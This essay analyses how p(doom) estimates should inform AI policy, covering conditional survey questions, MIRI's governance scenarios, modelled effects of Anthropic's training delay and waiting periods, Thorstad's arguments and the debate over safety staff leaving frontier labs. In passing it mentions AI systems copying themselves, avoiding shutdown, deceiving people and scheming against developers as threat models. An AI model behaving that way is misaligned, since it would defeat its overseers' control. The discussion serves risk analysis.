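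A decision-maker can sometimes do better than the market. A president knows a lot about how cautious her own government is. If she knows it is cautious, she should ask for the risk in cautious futures both with and without a treaty. In the example both are 10%, so she would see that the treaty has no effect on the risk.

### Better questions

A survey that asks only for a single p(doom) can't show how a policy would change the risk, however many people answer. Surveys can get closer by asking about causes. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. According to *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, he asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". He also asked how likely the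 same outcome was because of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively.

If respondents took "as a result of" strictly, the 20% is the probability that the future goes badly and that enough safety research would have prevented it. It therefore directly measures the benefit of doing enough research, provided the extra research does no harm of its own. But "enough" doesn't specify an amount of money, and a funder would need to know how much another billion dollars would reduce the 20%. The outcome is also far broader than extinction, since a comfortable future that falls far short of its potential might count.

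In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger advised caution about the answers because people's views may have affected whether they replied, and because the totals leave out respondents' many caveats. Another survey from that year gives a further reason for caution. It asked a similar group for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, without naming a cause, and the median answer was 10%. One of its organisers pointed out that the answers to this broader question should have been higher than the answers to Bensinger's. The samples and definitions differed somewhat, but people may also give a higher figure when a question names a possible cause.

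Questions about future events can be more precise, but most concern evidence, not policy. For its 2024 study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would most change their minds. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet the researchers expected one of the top questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

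That study's organisers meant it to measure how people's estimates change when they observe an event. If an evaluator reports a dangerous ability, people who hear about it should raise their estimates of the risk, but the report doesn't create the danger. It might even reduce the risk by prompting a law. Anyone using conditional forecasts to choose a policy has to ask instead how adopting the policy would change the risk.

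The LessWrong question about the risk under "present conditions using present techniques" holds both policy and technology fixed, which can exaggerate what a policy would achieve. Suppose superintelligence built with today's techniques would carry a 90% risk. Without any new law, ordinary engineering would reduce that to 60% by the time anyone could build it, and a treaty would reduce it further, to 30%. Comparing the treaty with "present techniques" would credit it with the full reduction of 60 percentage points, although engineering would have achieved 30 of those without it.

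Techniques might not improve in this way. Developers might find a more powerful training method that makes systems harder to inspect, and then the estimate for present techniques would be too low. Either way, the question should specify the policy and let respondents predict the techniques. "If policy stays as it is today" is a better condition than "if we build it with today's methods", unless the question is about today's methods, as when a company is deciding whether to start a particular training run.

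A participant in the LessWrong discussion prefers estimates that specify both how misaligned AI systems turn out to be and what precautions people take. For example, you could ask for the risk if AI systems scheme against their developers and a responsible company has a three-year lead. You then ask again with different precautions but the same scheming. This is close to what Pearl's method requires. It takes more questions than a magazine list has room for, but it would have shown immediately that the treaty was useless.

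If a survey has room for only two questions, their wording can help separate a treaty's effect from the circumstances that led to it. The survey could ask half its respondents to suppose that the leading governments adopt a particular treaty next year "as part of an unrelated trade bargain", and the other half to suppose that the bargain falls through. The story is contrived, but it gives respondents a reason not to assume that governments signed because they had become wise or because something terrible had happened, and it is easier to follow than an explanation of causation. Yudkowsky's question about the minimum policy that would prevent extinction is also about the effect of intervening.

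### Four futures from MIRI

Policies can be compared without percentages too. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI. Both work at MIRI, and they rate each scenario according to their own analysis:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
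| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

An "Off Switch" is the set of technical and legal systems that would let countries stop dangerous AI development together. A "Halt" is the moratorium, possibly decades long, that would follow if they used it. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. In Light-Touch, private companies develop AI with little regulation, much as they do now. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries limit each other's AI development by threatening to sabotage rival projects. "Bad lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship.

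The table is useful because it includes the other dangers a policy might bring. A national project could keep powerful systems away from terrorists, so it scores better on misuse than Light-Touch, but Barnett and Scher think it would make war and lock-in more likely. A p(doom) that covers only loss of control would leave out all of these effects. Someone comparing policies on extinction alone should still include the risk that enforcing one leads to a nuclear war.

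But the ratings can't show how much a halt would reduce the risk. A fall from "High" to "Low" could be from 90% to 10% or from 20% to 2%. The scenarios also combine a policy with the kind of world that would adopt it. War might be unlikely under a halt because the halt removes a reason to fight, or because countries that can agree on a halt are already on good terms. In the second case, pressing hostile governments into the same agreement wouldn't make war as unlikely.

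An attempt at a halt may also fail. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among a halt's drawbacks, and a failed attempt could lead to sabotage or an arms race. Their rating describes the halt scenario itself, so a campaigner would still have to weight it by the chance of achieving a halt and add the risks of a failed attempt.

Of the estimates in the table, Light-Touch is the closest to a default estimate. Barnett and Scher call it untenable because they expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes important to armies and economies. It is still useful for comparison because a default estimate doesn't have to be a forecast.

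### What does a six-week delay buy?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were better security for the model and better alignment, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

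The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported the group's estimate that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. The group has a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research, and its researchers can add a restriction to see how much later AI reaches a given milestone. Nobody knows the right settings for such a model, so the results vary widely and the researchers report the median.

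In Pearl's terms, this is intervening. The researchers impose the delay on a simulated company regardless of what the company is like, so they can't mistake the effects of a cautious culture for the effects of the delay. But they rely on the model to describe AI research correctly, and a mistake there would affect every comparison they make.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run amounts to a delay of a few days, largely because its staff can keep researching better methods and use them in January. Lifland expected more from another of Amodei's measures, a waiting period before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

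| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians too, and they assume that the rule stays in force throughout the rapid progress. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumed that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and got 37 days for the short wait and 126 for the 60-day one. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce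 the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't delay superintelligence that long, and leave open whether a year or two would be enough.

To get a reduction in risk from these figures, you also need to know how much safer the world would become during the delay. As an invented example, suppose a year of extra safety work would lower the risk of extinction by 6 percentage points, with each day contributing equally. Two and a half days would then lower it by about 0.04 of a percentage point, and 126 days by about 2 points.

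Even that calculation could greatly underestimate the benefit of Anthropic's delay, because it counts only the days by which dangerous AI arrives later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that the company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. If that work made it harder to steal a dangerous model and so lowered the risk by half a percentage point, the benefit would be about twelve times that calculated from a delay of two and a half days, and it would remain even if dangerous AI arrived no later.

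A delay can also make later progress more sudden. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that companies agree to limit how well their models predict text until people understand AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would have strong reasons to keep improving their algorithms under such a limit. If someone stole the unused improvements, or a company broke the agreement, progress could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Society would then have less time to react to each advance. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think the benefit of the extra time probably outweighs the harm of the later rush, but they would prefer that it also limit research on algorithms.

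The effect on risk also depends on rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. If American companies held back their new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink America's lead, but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk takes this as a reason to think America could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

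Lifland still thinks an agreement is probably necessary, because getting the risk very low would take many years and the American lead is much shorter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland takes him to think that a domestic slowdown might be enough. The two men seem to disagree mainly about how much risk each policy would leave. They could check this by giving two numbers for each policy, since "very small" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

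### A statement that can be checked

Marta now knows that her 90% and 10% exaggerated what a treaty would do. A statement based on her corrected figures might read:

> "I put the risk that AI causes human extinction before 2100 at 84% if there is no treaty against building superintelligence and policy stays as it is in December 2026. If the leading governments adopted such a treaty by 2030 and enforced it, I'd put the risk at 34%. The 34% applies to governments as they are, not just to the careful ones that are most likely to sign. I think there's a 20% chance they'll adopt and enforce the treaty, and I don't expect any other new law to matter much, so my overall estimate is 74%. I could be far off. The risk without a treaty might be anywhere from 60% to 95%, the risk with one from 10% to 60%, and the chance of getting one from 5% to 40%. But I'd be surprised if the treaty lowered the risk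 by less than 20 points."

The overall figure follows from the others, since (0.2 × 0.34) + (0.8 × 0.84) = 0.74. That shortcut works with her corrected figures because the treaty lowers the risk by 50 percentage points in both cautious and careless futures. If it helped much more in one kind of future than in the other, she would have to calculate each separately and add the results.

She gives the treaty's effect its own range because her other ranges don't determine it. The lowest risk she gives without the treaty and the highest she gives with it are both 60%, and if both were correct, the treaty would do nothing. But if AI is less dangerous than she thinks, it is probably less dangerous with a treaty as well, so those two extremes are unlikely to occur together. She can therefore be very unsure how dangerous AI is and still be fairly confident that the treaty would help.

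A critic can now say which part of the estimate is wrong. An engineer might dispute the 84%, a diplomat the 20%, and an arms inspector the 34%, and each would need different evidence. For a radio interview, she could shorten the estimate to "about 84% by 2100 if nothing changes, about 34% with a treaty, and I doubt we'll get the treaty."

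## When does a high estimate count against a policy?

The case for the treaty rests on how much it would lower the risk of extinction, which Marta estimates would fall from 84% to 34%. A critic could accept those numbers and still oppose the treaty because a one in three chance of extinction would remain, but the case doesn't depend on the remaining risk being low. A high starting risk weakens the case only if it makes the reduction smaller, and whether it does depends on how the policy works.

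### How far can a policy move a very high risk?

Suppose an emergency shutdown system would stop one in ten AI catastrophes, whatever their cause. It would cut a 50% risk to 45% and a 98% risk to about 88%, so it would achieve more when the risk is higher.

A high estimate of extinction risk may count against safety research. Such research helps most in futures where a little more knowledge would be enough for alignment to succeed. Someone who puts the risk at 98% presumably thinks alignment is far beyond what researchers can manage, and so expects few such futures.

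A simple way to model this is with log-odds, which Yudkowsky used to measure "dignity". If the research lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 1, it divides the odds by about 2.7 (using natural logarithms). A starting risk of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which the research lowers to 0.37 to 1, a risk of 27%. A starting risk of 98% means odds of 49 to 1, which fall to 18 to 1, still a risk of 95%.

| Starting risk | After lowering the log-odds by 1 | After cutting the risk by a tenth |
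|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% (down 1.3 points) | 1.8% (down 0.2 points) |
| 50% | 27% (down 23 points) | 45% (down 5 points) |
| 98% | 95% (down 3 points) | 88% (down 10 points) |

A funder who can pay for either the research or the shutdown system, but not both, should choose the research if the risk estimate is 50% and the shutdown system if it is 98%. On these assumptions, the better choice changes at about 94%. MIRI's turn from research towards policy makes sense for the same reason.

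A high estimate of extinction risk counts against a policy when the money could do more elsewhere, or when the policy has dangers of its own. If enforcing a policy carried a risk of war as bad as five percentage points of extinction risk, it would be worth enforcing if it cut extinction risk by 23 points, but not if it cut it by three. A high estimate doesn't make the research worthless, because even at 98%, lowering the risk by three points would save about 250 million lives on average.

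A LessWrong post, *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, argues that whether the risk is 1% or 99% would hardly change the choice of projects. Judging by the table, this seems wrong. A commenter defends the claim by saying that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% both make the future ten times as valuable. Only the second cut does, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, while the first raises it from 90% to 99%, a gain of a tenth. Both cuts lower the risk by nine percentage points, so they save the same number of lives on average. Another participant gave the better advice to multiply the size of the risk by the change you think you can make to it.

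### Thorstad's cancelling risk

People often argue for reducing extinction risk by pointing to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. The philosopher David Thorstad found that a high estimate of the risk weakens this argument. His paper *High risk, low reward*, summarised by Riley Harris, starts from a very simple model.

Suppose that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. If humanity gets through this century, it gains the value of this century, plus the next one if it survives that too, and so on:

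> *v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v* / *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, getting through this one is worth five centuries. At 2%, it is worth fifty.

Now suppose a policy removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and changes nothing afterwards. It lowers the risk by *f* × *r*, and so raises the chance of gaining that future by the same amount. The policy is therefore worth:

> (*f* × *r*) × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*

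If every century carries the same risk, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, while halving a 2% risk raises it by only one, but the expected future is ten times as long at the lower risk. Both reductions are therefore worth half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

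A policy that cuts risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth even less when risk is high. One point is worth half the value of a century when the risk is 2%, but a twentieth when it is 20%. If later centuries are better, high risk also makes the same fractional cut worth less, because humanity is less likely to reach those better centuries. For example, if the next century is worth twice as much as this one, the one after that three times as much, and so on, halving the risk is worth 25 times the value of this century at 2% but only 2.5 times at 20%.

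Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more important than anything else, but he accepts that it may be worth doing as one priority among several. On his model, Marta's treaty, which cuts the risk from 84% to 34%, is worth about 60% of a century of human life, far more than most laws achieve. Marta's argument also never relied on distant generations. Cutting the risk by 50 percentage points saves, on average, about four billion of the people now alive, however long humanity lasts after them.

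### After the dangerous period

A campaigner who does rely on distant generations can reply with the "time of perils" hypothesis, which is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and the risk will fall permanently if it gets through.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last another 1,000 centuries. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which adds 100 centuries to humanity's expected future. If this century's risk were 2%, halving it would add only 10. A high estimate of this century's risk therefore strengthens the case for action if later centuries are much safer.

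The dangerous period has to be short, though. If the risk stayed at 20% a century for ten centuries before falling to 0.1%, halving it in the first century alone would be worth about 14 centuries instead of 100, because humanity would probably die out in one of the other nine. According to Harris, Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs the high risk to last less than 50 centuries and then fall below 1% per century.

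An AI policy is therefore worth 100 centuries only if it leads to lasting safety, either because a ban holds or, as MIRI intends, because researchers use the added time to learn how to build superintelligence safely. A treaty that prevents superintelligence for 30 years and then lapses with alignment no better understood would only delay the danger.

Other risks would have to fall too. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10, which leaves roughly 7% for everything else. If that 7% recurred every century, surviving this one would add only about 15 centuries on average, even if AI never posed a risk again.

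Thorstad considers three reasons why the overall risk might fall and finds them all unconvincing:

- Humanity's wisdom may catch up with its power. Ord and others have suggested this, but Thorstad thinks nobody has made the argument precise enough to support the hypothesis.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety, so that risk first rises with economic growth and then falls. Thorstad thinks this is the best argument. But the model behind it assumes that risk comes from consumption, when the worst dangers seem to come from new technology.
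- People may settle other planets. That would help against some disasters, but probably not against engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

A reader of Harris's summary objected that the paper gives artificial general intelligence only a footnote. According to this reader, most people who believe in the time of perils do so mainly because they expect a well-aligned superintelligence to protect humanity from all other dangers. Another reader called that idea "severely unproven". Someone who relies on it to justify a treaty has to be pessimistic about what superintelligence would do now but fairly optimistic about what it will eventually do.

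### Can a guess justify a ban?

Marta admits that her estimate could be far off. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates like hers are too weak to support burdensome laws, and in October 2026 they reissued *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Their case rests partly on statistics and partly on the political principle that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. By that principle, a government that forbids companies to release AI models openly owes those companies and their users an explanation, and an expert's estimate of 20% doesn't count as one if the expert can't explain the number.

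When forecasters have been right before, we sometimes trust them even if they can't explain their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record doesn't help with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports it, but the other never gives a figure below 1%, and so might say 1% when the truth is one in a million. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling the two apart with one common scoring rule, and a trillion with another. The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule, but nobody has made that many about anything resembling extinction.

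Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They want governments to reject limits on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists is reason enough to believe, because the reward would be infinite. Similarly, if you count everyone who might ever live, even a tiny risk of extinction seems to outweigh every other concern. The comparison is a good objection to a campaigner who puts the risk at one in a million, but it doesn't apply to one who puts it at 10% and counts only people alive today.

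A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty weakens arguments against restrictions as well as arguments for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and that is also a judgement about something nobody can measure.

Voting against a restriction relies on such a judgement too. Suppose a law would halve the risk of extinction, but its costs are as bad as adding one percentage point to that risk. The law is worth passing if the risk without it is above 2%. A legislator who votes no may well be right, but she must think that the risk is lower than that, that the law wouldn't halve it, or that the costs are greater.

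Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to coerce others, and a legislator who votes no isn't coercing anybody. But the people exposed to the risk haven't agreed to it either, and for aircraft engines the manufacturer already bears the burden of proof.

Weak evidence counts most against expensive laws whose only benefit is a lower risk of extinction, such as a ban on training large models. It counts much less against requiring companies to report accidents, which is cheap and useful in any case. Raising the estimate doesn't help, because a guess of 90% is no better supported than a guess of 20%. Campaigners who want a ban would do better to look for evidence of how AI could cause extinction, as scientists did for the causes of ozone depletion.

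### One figure, several policies

Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Other people want to ban superintelligence because of a risk no higher than that.

Yoshua Bengio, whose estimate in 2023 was 20%, has supported more than one response. He and Geoffrey Hinton signed the 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, he said he would develop safe, powerful AI "like a Manhattan project", for the benefit of the whole world and not for war. Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, runs a company that builds some of the most capable models.

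Which policy a high estimate supports depends on where you think the risk comes from. If nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, a halt makes sense. If the main problem is that companies neglect safety to beat each other, a single government project might be safer. And if somebody will build superintelligence anyway and careful builders do it much more safely, careful people should keep working on the most advanced models.

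A single p(doom) can also combine dangers that call for opposite policies. In the discussion of *Precise P(doom)*, someone who works on setting priorities wrote that whether to race depends on how the risk of an accident compares with the risk from other people's use of the technology. Suppose two ministers both put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25%. One attributes 20 points to losing control of AI and 5 to a hostile dictatorship getting it first, while the other attributes 5 to losing control and 20 to the dictatorship. The first has a strong reason to slow down and the second to hurry.

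### Why Amodei stays

Amodei argues that a careful company can lower the risk for everyone, including the risk from its rivals' models. Anthropic can publish safety methods that other companies adopt, and it can compete for staff. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and believes the overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

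He admits that the strategy has a drawback, because a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the whole field.

Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because it would deprive people of cures and prosperity, and authoritarian states might build the technology first. He also believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

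But his view of slowing down has changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could use extra time to study how such behaviour arises.

Critics doubt the promise to stop. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces several complaints by Nathan Calvin. Calvin says that Anthropic's current safety policy abandons the company's earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. He also objects to the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered him with examples of caution that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to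 companies based in China.

Zvi made a related complaint in January in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. In the essay Zvi was reviewing, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and "self-fulfilling". But according to Zvi, Amodei also states flatly that others will go ahead whatever Anthropic does, a forecast that can be self-fulfilling too.

### Why Bengio wants safety staff to leave

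On October 8, 2026, Bengio published an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

Bengio had already told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. In the letter, he rejects two versions of this view: that the United States must automate AI research before China does, and that each American company must win because it alone will use the technology morally. He thinks neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, and he doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it.

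He grants that there are real reasons to stay, especially the information and resources that insiders have. He also admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. His admission is a fair warning to anyone persuaded by the argument for staying, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, but he writes that it lacks time and people. So his advice depends on what employees would achieve elsewhere as well as on what they achieve in their current jobs. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition pushes every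 frontier company to spend too little on safety.

Employees can take a middle course between quitting and quietly carrying on. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants them to object loudly from inside and sometimes to resign in public. He thinks this works partly because the companies fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep the people they need.

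### The estimates on which they differ

Amodei's 25% and Bengio's 20% are so close that they can't explain the disagreement. The two men differ on what would happen under particular conditions:

- The risk if careful people leave the frontier. Amodei thinks their presence lowers it for the whole industry. Bengio thinks it makes too little difference to the race.
- The risk if American companies hold back and China doesn't. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. Bengio doesn't accept this as a reason to race, since he thinks nobody is ready to build it safely.
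- The risk if a careful company builds the technology. Amodei thinks the right choices can make it very small. Bengio sees no company that is prepared.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first of these. Suppose there is a 20% chance that companies and governments agree on a slowdown, and that the risk is 5% if they do and 30% if the race continues. The overall risk is (0.2 × 5%) + (0.8 × 30%) = 25%.

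Now suppose that hundreds of safety staff resign in public, and that this raises the chance of a slowdown to 30%. If the race continues anyway, it is more dangerous without them. If the risk in that case rises from 30% to 32%, the overall risk falls to 23.9% and they were right to leave, but if it rises to 35%, the overall risk rises to 26% and they should have stayed. Neither Amodei nor Bengio has published figures like these, but they need some view of both effects.

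Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race is happening and just try to make their own work as safe as possible. In terms of the example, they assume they can't change the 20%. If they are right, resigning could only make things worse.

A high estimate of the risk in a continuing race does favor leaving, because it means the staff can do little to reduce that risk by staying. Suppose the risk in a continuing race is 95% if they stay. The overall risk is then 77%. If they leave and raise the chance of a slowdown to 30%, the overall risk falls to 71.5%, even if their absence makes catastrophe certain whenever the race continues.

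### Scott Alexander's fallback

The blogger Scott Alexander started a larger version of this argument in the autumn of 2026 with a post against what he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". This is the view that safety-minded employees, companies and countries must all stop, whether or not anyone follows.

In a reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander gives a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, as his first choice, and a pause among the most safety-minded companies as his second. But he doubts that the first will happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, which he calls Plan C. Under Plan C, the safety-minded companies would build up a lead, use it to make their AI safe, and release that AI just before less careful rivals caught up. He worries that resignations and unilateral stops would use up the lead.

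Scott Alexander puts his overall p(doom) at 25%, but he thinks a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of working. Zvi reproduces these figures in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander reached the second figure by reasoning that the world would then be much better than the one he expects, so the risk should be a little less than half of 25%.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Zvi adds that the plan could fail even if the company did solve it, because nobody has a good plan for what to do with the resulting AI systems. He also disputes that there is a trade-off between the pause and the fallback, and suspects that reasonable resignations would help both. If so, safety staff should resign.

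Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects to the fallback whatever its odds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it is in practice the same as the openly nationalist case for racing, since both rest on the claim that "we are the good guys" and must therefore get there first. He wants people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. A plan to win because you are the careful one fails this test, because your rivals can believe the same about themselves. This is also a reason to distrust the estimates behind the plan, since a company's staff are badly placed to judge how much worse the race would be without their company.

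Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution and formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he describes a company that stops its research into more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes the research if nobody follows. This would test whether one company's example makes a slowdown more likely, and the company would lose only part of its lead if the example failed. Irving concedes that the restart is hard to arrange, because the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following.

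Irving's estimate is twice Alexander's. He put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in an article for Time, which Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken* quotes. In the same sentence, he said that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.
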